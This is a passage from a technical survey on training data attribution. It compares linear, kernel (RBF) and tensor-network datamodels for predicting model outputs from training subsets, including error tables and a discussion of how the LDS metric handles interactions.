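Zhang and colleagues avoid listing the terms at all. Their kernel surrogate predicts the output for a new subset from the outputs of similar subsets. It measures the similarity of subsets S and S′ by

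k(S, S′) = e^(−γD),

where D is the number of units that are in one subset but not the other, and γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. This is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel applied to the inclusion vectors. The prediction for S is

θ₁k(S₁, S) + … + θₘk(Sₘ, S),

where S₁, …, Sₘ are the observed subsets. There is one weight per observed subset, however many units there are. The weights solve (K + λI)θ = F, where K contains the similarities between observed subsets, F contains their outputs, and λ is the strength of a penalty. Without the penalty, the surrogate can reproduce any set of observed outputs exactly, so only its accuracy on new subsets is informative.

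An RBF kernel can represent interactions of every order but favours low-order ones. Writing the kernel in the Fourier basis for p = 1/2 shows this. With 50 units and Zhang and colleagues' default γ of 1/50, the penalty on a squared coefficient is about 100 times larger for a pair than for a single unit, and 100 times larger for a triple than for a pair. High-order interactions therefore need much stronger evidence to affect the predictions.

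Fitting the surrogate still requires an output for each of the m subsets. Zhang and colleagues estimate these outputs without retraining:

1. Compute the network's outputs and gradients once for every example, at the starting parameters.
2. As in TRAK, replace the network with a linear approximation, here around the starting parameters, and shrink the gradients with a random projection.
3. Fit this approximation to each subset. For a classifier, that is a logistic regression with the gradients as features, which takes only seconds.
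4. Use the fitted change in parameters to estimate the test loss for that subset.

The estimated outputs can still contain interactions because each subset has its own regression, whose curvature depends on the retained data, as in least squares. But the shortcut cannot capture interactions that arise because the network learns different features from different subsets. The linear approximation's average relative error was between 0.4% and 2.4% on four tasks. This is small compared with the output, but for attribution the relevant comparison is with the differences in output between subsets.

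The table shows the error of several surrogates on these tasks. In the in-context learning task, the units are examples in the prompt of a language model with fixed weights, and in the reinforcement learning task they are ten robot manipulation tasks.

| Task | Units | Linear | Degree-1 kernel | Degree-2 kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 25 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
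| In-context learning | 50 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Part of the difference between the linear and RBF columns comes from shrinking the weights rather than from interactions. The degree-1 kernel is also additive, but a penalty shrinks its weights. In modular arithmetic, it closes more than three-quarters of the gap. The linear model there estimated 26 numbers from only 40 subsets, so much of its error probably came from noisy weights. On CIFAR-10, the degree-1 kernel closes less than a fifth of the gap, which points to real interactions. That is surprising because each unit was a random sample of 1,000 images, and there is no obvious reason for particular random samples to interact strongly.

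The kernel surrogate also ranked subsets better than the linear one, with a correlation of 0.54 instead of 0.43 on an in-context coin-flip task and 0.80 instead of 0.76 in reinforcement learning. For modular addition, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.12 across five runs. The modular addition and reinforcement learning tests had only 50 subsets each, 40 of which were used for fitting, so their correlations are imprecise.

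One experiment suggests that the training algorithm affects how additive a model is. Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer on a quadratic arithmetic task, using subsets with 90% of the data. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the curvature of the loss kept growing during training, and the correlation between the linear surrogate's predictions and the retrained models' outputs eventually fell to 0.01. With the same data and architecture but either of two optimisers that limit curvature, the correlation stayed roughly constant.

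### Sums of products and chains

A kernel surrogate treats all units alike, and the similarity of two subsets depends only on how many units they differ in. The tensor-network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues instead learn which units combine. The simpler kind, called CP after a standard tensor decomposition, predicts the output as a sum of R products,

f(S) ≈ sum over r of (α_r1 + β_r1·z₁)(α_r2 + β_r2·z₂)…(α_rn + β_rn·zₙ).

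Each unit contributes one factor to each product. The factor is α when the unit is absent and α + β when it is present, so setting β to 0 and α to 1 removes the unit's effect on that product. Expanding the products gives interactions of every order up to n, but their coefficients are all determined by the 2nR values of α and β. With 24 units and four products, there are 192 of these values, whereas a full cubic model has 2,325 coefficients.

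The other kind, the tensor train, goes through the units in a fixed order and updates a short list of numbers at each one, using one matrix if the unit is present and another if it is absent. Suppose a question needs fact A, supplied by groups 1 to 3, and fact B, supplied by groups 4 to 6. As explained earlier, two numbers are enough when the suppliers of each fact are next to each other. The first is 1 while the current fact is missing, and the second is 1 once a group has supplied it, so the list starts at (1, 0). A group that is present moves the 1 to the second position, and an absent group changes nothing. Between groups 3 and 4, the second number moves to the first position to start fact B, and the second position is reset to 0. If fact A was missing, both numbers are 0 from then on. After group 6, the second number is the output.

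Heidari and colleagues fit either kind by minimising the squared error on the observed subsets plus a penalty. They use held-out subsets to choose the number of products or the length of the list. Because the unknown numbers multiply one another, there is no formula for the best fit, and the result can depend on where the optimisation starts.

### A reasoning task with 24 groups

Their main test is a synthetic task designed to have strong interactions. Each question gives a starting number and three relations to apply in turn, and every relation adds a fixed amount, modulo 31. For example, starting at 2 and adding 4, 7 and 3 gives 16. One of the three relations is always in the training data. Each of the other two appears in three of the 24 optional groups, and those three groups contain identical examples. A correct answer therefore requires at least one of the three groups for each of these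 two relations.

Heidari and colleagues included each group with probability 1/2 and trained a separate eight-layer transformer from scratch on each sampled subset. The output was the log-probability of the correct final answer, averaged over all 31 starting numbers. They fitted datamodels for ten different sequences of relations and tested them on 256 new subsets. The largest budget, 1,024 subsets, is about 0.006% of all possible subsets.

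The normalised error in the table is the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the outputs, so always predicting the mean would give 1. "Joint removal" is the typical error when the datamodels fitted to 1,024 subsets predict the change after all three groups that supply one relation are removed from the full set. Matching pursuit adds product terms one at a time, choosing those that best explain the remaining error.

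| Datamodel | Normalised error, 512 subsets | Normalised error, 1,024 subsets | Joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Quadratic | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Cubic | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.869 |
| Cubic, matching pursuit | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| RBF kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| Sum of products (CP) | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| Chain (tensor train) | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

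All of these datamodels, including the linear one, adjust separately for the number of groups in the subset, so diminishing returns from more data alone do not explain the linear model's large error. A lack of observations is not the main cause either, because doubling their number barely reduced the error.

An idealised version of the task explains these results. Suppose the output is 1 if a subset covers both relations and 0 otherwise. In a Fourier expansion at p = 1/2, single groups account for 40% of the variance, pairs for 41%, triples for 16% and larger combinations for 3%. With unlimited observations, the normalised error would be 0.60 for a linear model, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.03 for a cubic one. The linear model's measured error is close to this limit, but the quadratic and cubic models are far from theirs, because fitting them meant estimating 301 and 2,325 weights from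 about 820 subsets (the rest of the 1,024 were used to choose settings). So the tensor models probably did better because they have fewer parameters, not because they can represent interactions above third order. With many more subsets, a cubic model might well outperform them.

### Better on average, worse on chosen groups

Matching pursuit shows that accuracy on random subsets does not guarantee accuracy on chosen groups. With 1,024 subsets, its normalised error was 0.271, compared with 0.669 for the linear model, but its error on joint removals was 6.3, compared with 2.7. Since the output is a log-probability, these joint-removal errors mean misjudging the change in probability by a factor of about 540 for matching pursuit and about 15 for the linear model. When the number of subsets increased from 512 to 1,024, matching pursuit's normalised error fell from 0.635 to 0.271, but its joint-removal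 error rose from 4.4 to 6.3.

The likely cause is extrapolation from random halves to nearly full sets. A product of three inclusion indicators equals 1 in only about an eighth of random halves. All such products equal 1 for the full set, and two-thirds of them still do when three groups are removed. Errors in the weights on these products partly cancel in random halves but can add up near the full set.

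Exact weights would not entirely solve the problem. In the idealised task, removing all the sources of one relation from the full set lowers the output by 1. The best linear model for random halves predicts a drop of 0.66, the best quadratic model 0.94 and the best cubic model 0.88. Adding the triple terms to the quadratic model reduces the average error from 0.19 to 0.03 but worsens the prediction for this removal.

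Removing a single group should change nothing here, because two other groups supply the same examples. The linear model's typical error was 1.18, compared with 0.56 for the chain. But a prediction based on subset size alone also had an error of 0.56, and that prediction was nearly useless for random subsets, where its normalised error was 0.918.

Other tests on this family of tasks gave mixed results:

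- In a version with 12 groups and three optional relations, Heidari and colleagues ranked all 220 triples by predicted three-way interaction, to see whether those that cover every relation came first. With 160 newly observed subsets, the chain had an average precision (a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking) of 0.76, against 0.32 for the cubic model. With 48 or 64 subsets, the cubic model was ahead.
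- In the 24-group version, they used each datamodel to choose the best three groups to train on. With 1,024 subsets, the chain's choice covered every relation for eight of the ten sequences, as did the linear model's. The cubic models and the RBF kernel succeeded for all ten.
- A tree-shaped tensor network did poorly on the 24-group task, with a normalised error of 0.766, so a compact form helps only if it suits the data. The chain also had an advantage, since one of its two candidate orderings used knowledge of which groups supply which relation. The sum of products does not depend on the order and did nearly as well.

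### Less artificial tasks

Heidari and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on documents that link sports with kinds of music. Each of the five links had one group of sport documents and one group of music documents, and the researchers observed 88 subsets of these ten groups. On held-out subsets, the linear model explained 58% of the variance, the quadratic model 57%, and a sum of five products 67%. An average of several such sums with different numbers of products explained 73%.

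The quadratic result does not rule out that interactions matter here. That model had 56 weights to estimate from fewer than 88 outcomes, so less precise estimates may have cancelled the benefit of its added flexibility. The sum of products was also sensitive to the details of fitting, since choosing the best of eight fits gave 62%, lower than the single fit. The standard deviations of 5 to 11 percentage points do not include variation from new training runs, because the 15 test splits reused the same fine-tuned models, nearly all from one random seed.

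Two experiments used AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes, with different results. In one, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on all 256 subsets of eight groups, at six adapter sizes and with three seeds. They then compared the Banzhaf and Shapley values computed from each datamodel with the exact values. With 128 observed subsets, the relative error in Banzhaf values was 0.163 for the chain, 0.170 for the linear model and 0.201 for the quadratic model. For Shapley values, the error was 0.329 for the chain and 0.356 for the linear model, but only 0.123 for a method designed solely to estimate Shapley values. Across all budgets, the RBF kernel and models with a limited interaction order did better than the tensor models.

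The other experiment used a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often words occur in each class. With 128 subsets of ten groups, the linear model had a normalised error of 0.52 and the chain 0.04. Each group contained articles from only one class, and each class was spread over two or three groups, so a random subset often lacks a whole class. This probably makes the groups within a class redundant, like the suppliers of one relation. Even a simple classifier can have strong interactions if the units are chosen this way.

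The benefit also varied in other experiments. For a classifier of human movements, the chain had less than half the linear model's error with 512 subsets, but about the same error with 128. In another experiment, each subset consisted of four examples for a prompt, chosen from 500 candidates, and the best nonlinear models reduced the typical error by 7% to 10%. The 800 subsets used for fitting contained at most 4,800 of the 124,750 possible pairs of examples, so no method could have measured most pair interactions directly.

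The most direct measurement of the share of variance that a linear model misses doesn't require an interaction model. For a task with arithmetic expressions, Heidari and colleagues trained on all 256 subsets of eight groups of training data and calculated how much of the variance the best linear fit leaves unexplained. This share peaked at about 66% during training and was about 22% at the end. By the earlier formula, additive scores could achieve a correlation of at most about 0.58 at the peak and 0.88 at the end. The kind of interaction also changed. Two halves of the hardest training data reinforced each other when the model was beginning to learn the task but were redundant once it had finished.

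### Scoring predictions for whole subsets

The standard LDS sums scores, so it cannot reflect interactions that a datamodel captures. Heidari and colleagues measured the resulting loss in a version of the reasoning task with eight groups and three optional relations. They calculated Shapley values from each fitted datamodel and ranked subsets of four groups by the sums of these values. They then ranked the same subsets by the datamodel's predictions.

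| Datamodel | LDS of summed Shapley values | Rank correlation of direct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Quadratic | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| RBF kernel | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| Chain | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The four datamodels have almost the same LDS, but the three with interactions predict the subsets about twice as well as the linear one. Better scores could not have closed much of this gap. If the output is 1 when a subset covers all three relations and 0 otherwise, giving equal scores to the six groups that affect the output and zero to the other two yields an LDS of 0.53.

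In the version with 12 groups, the chain's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.16, compared with an LDS of 0.03, and all the other datamodels were near zero on both measures. Rank correlation is a poor measure here because only eight of the 220 subsets of three groups cover every relation. A prediction that separated those eight from the rest, but gave the other 212 the same value, would have a correlation of only 0.32.

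The LDS can account for interactions by using each method's own prediction for the subset instead of the sum of its scores, which changes nothing for an additive method. Zhang and colleagues already calculate what they call the LDS this way, so the values for their kernel surrogate are not comparable with values computed from summed scores. The change also allows a fair test of methods that never produce individual scores. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes one such method, AirRep, which converts each training example into a vector, combines the vectors of a whole group with an attention mechanism, and compares the result with the query. An example's contribution can therefore depend on which others are in the group.

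A comparison on direct predictions also has to account for the observations each method uses. The datamodels in this section are fitted to the outputs of models retrained on other subsets, often hundreds of them, whereas an influence function may need only one trained model. Heidari and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to datamodels fitted to the same observations, and say that a comparison with gradient-based attribution would need a separate protocol.
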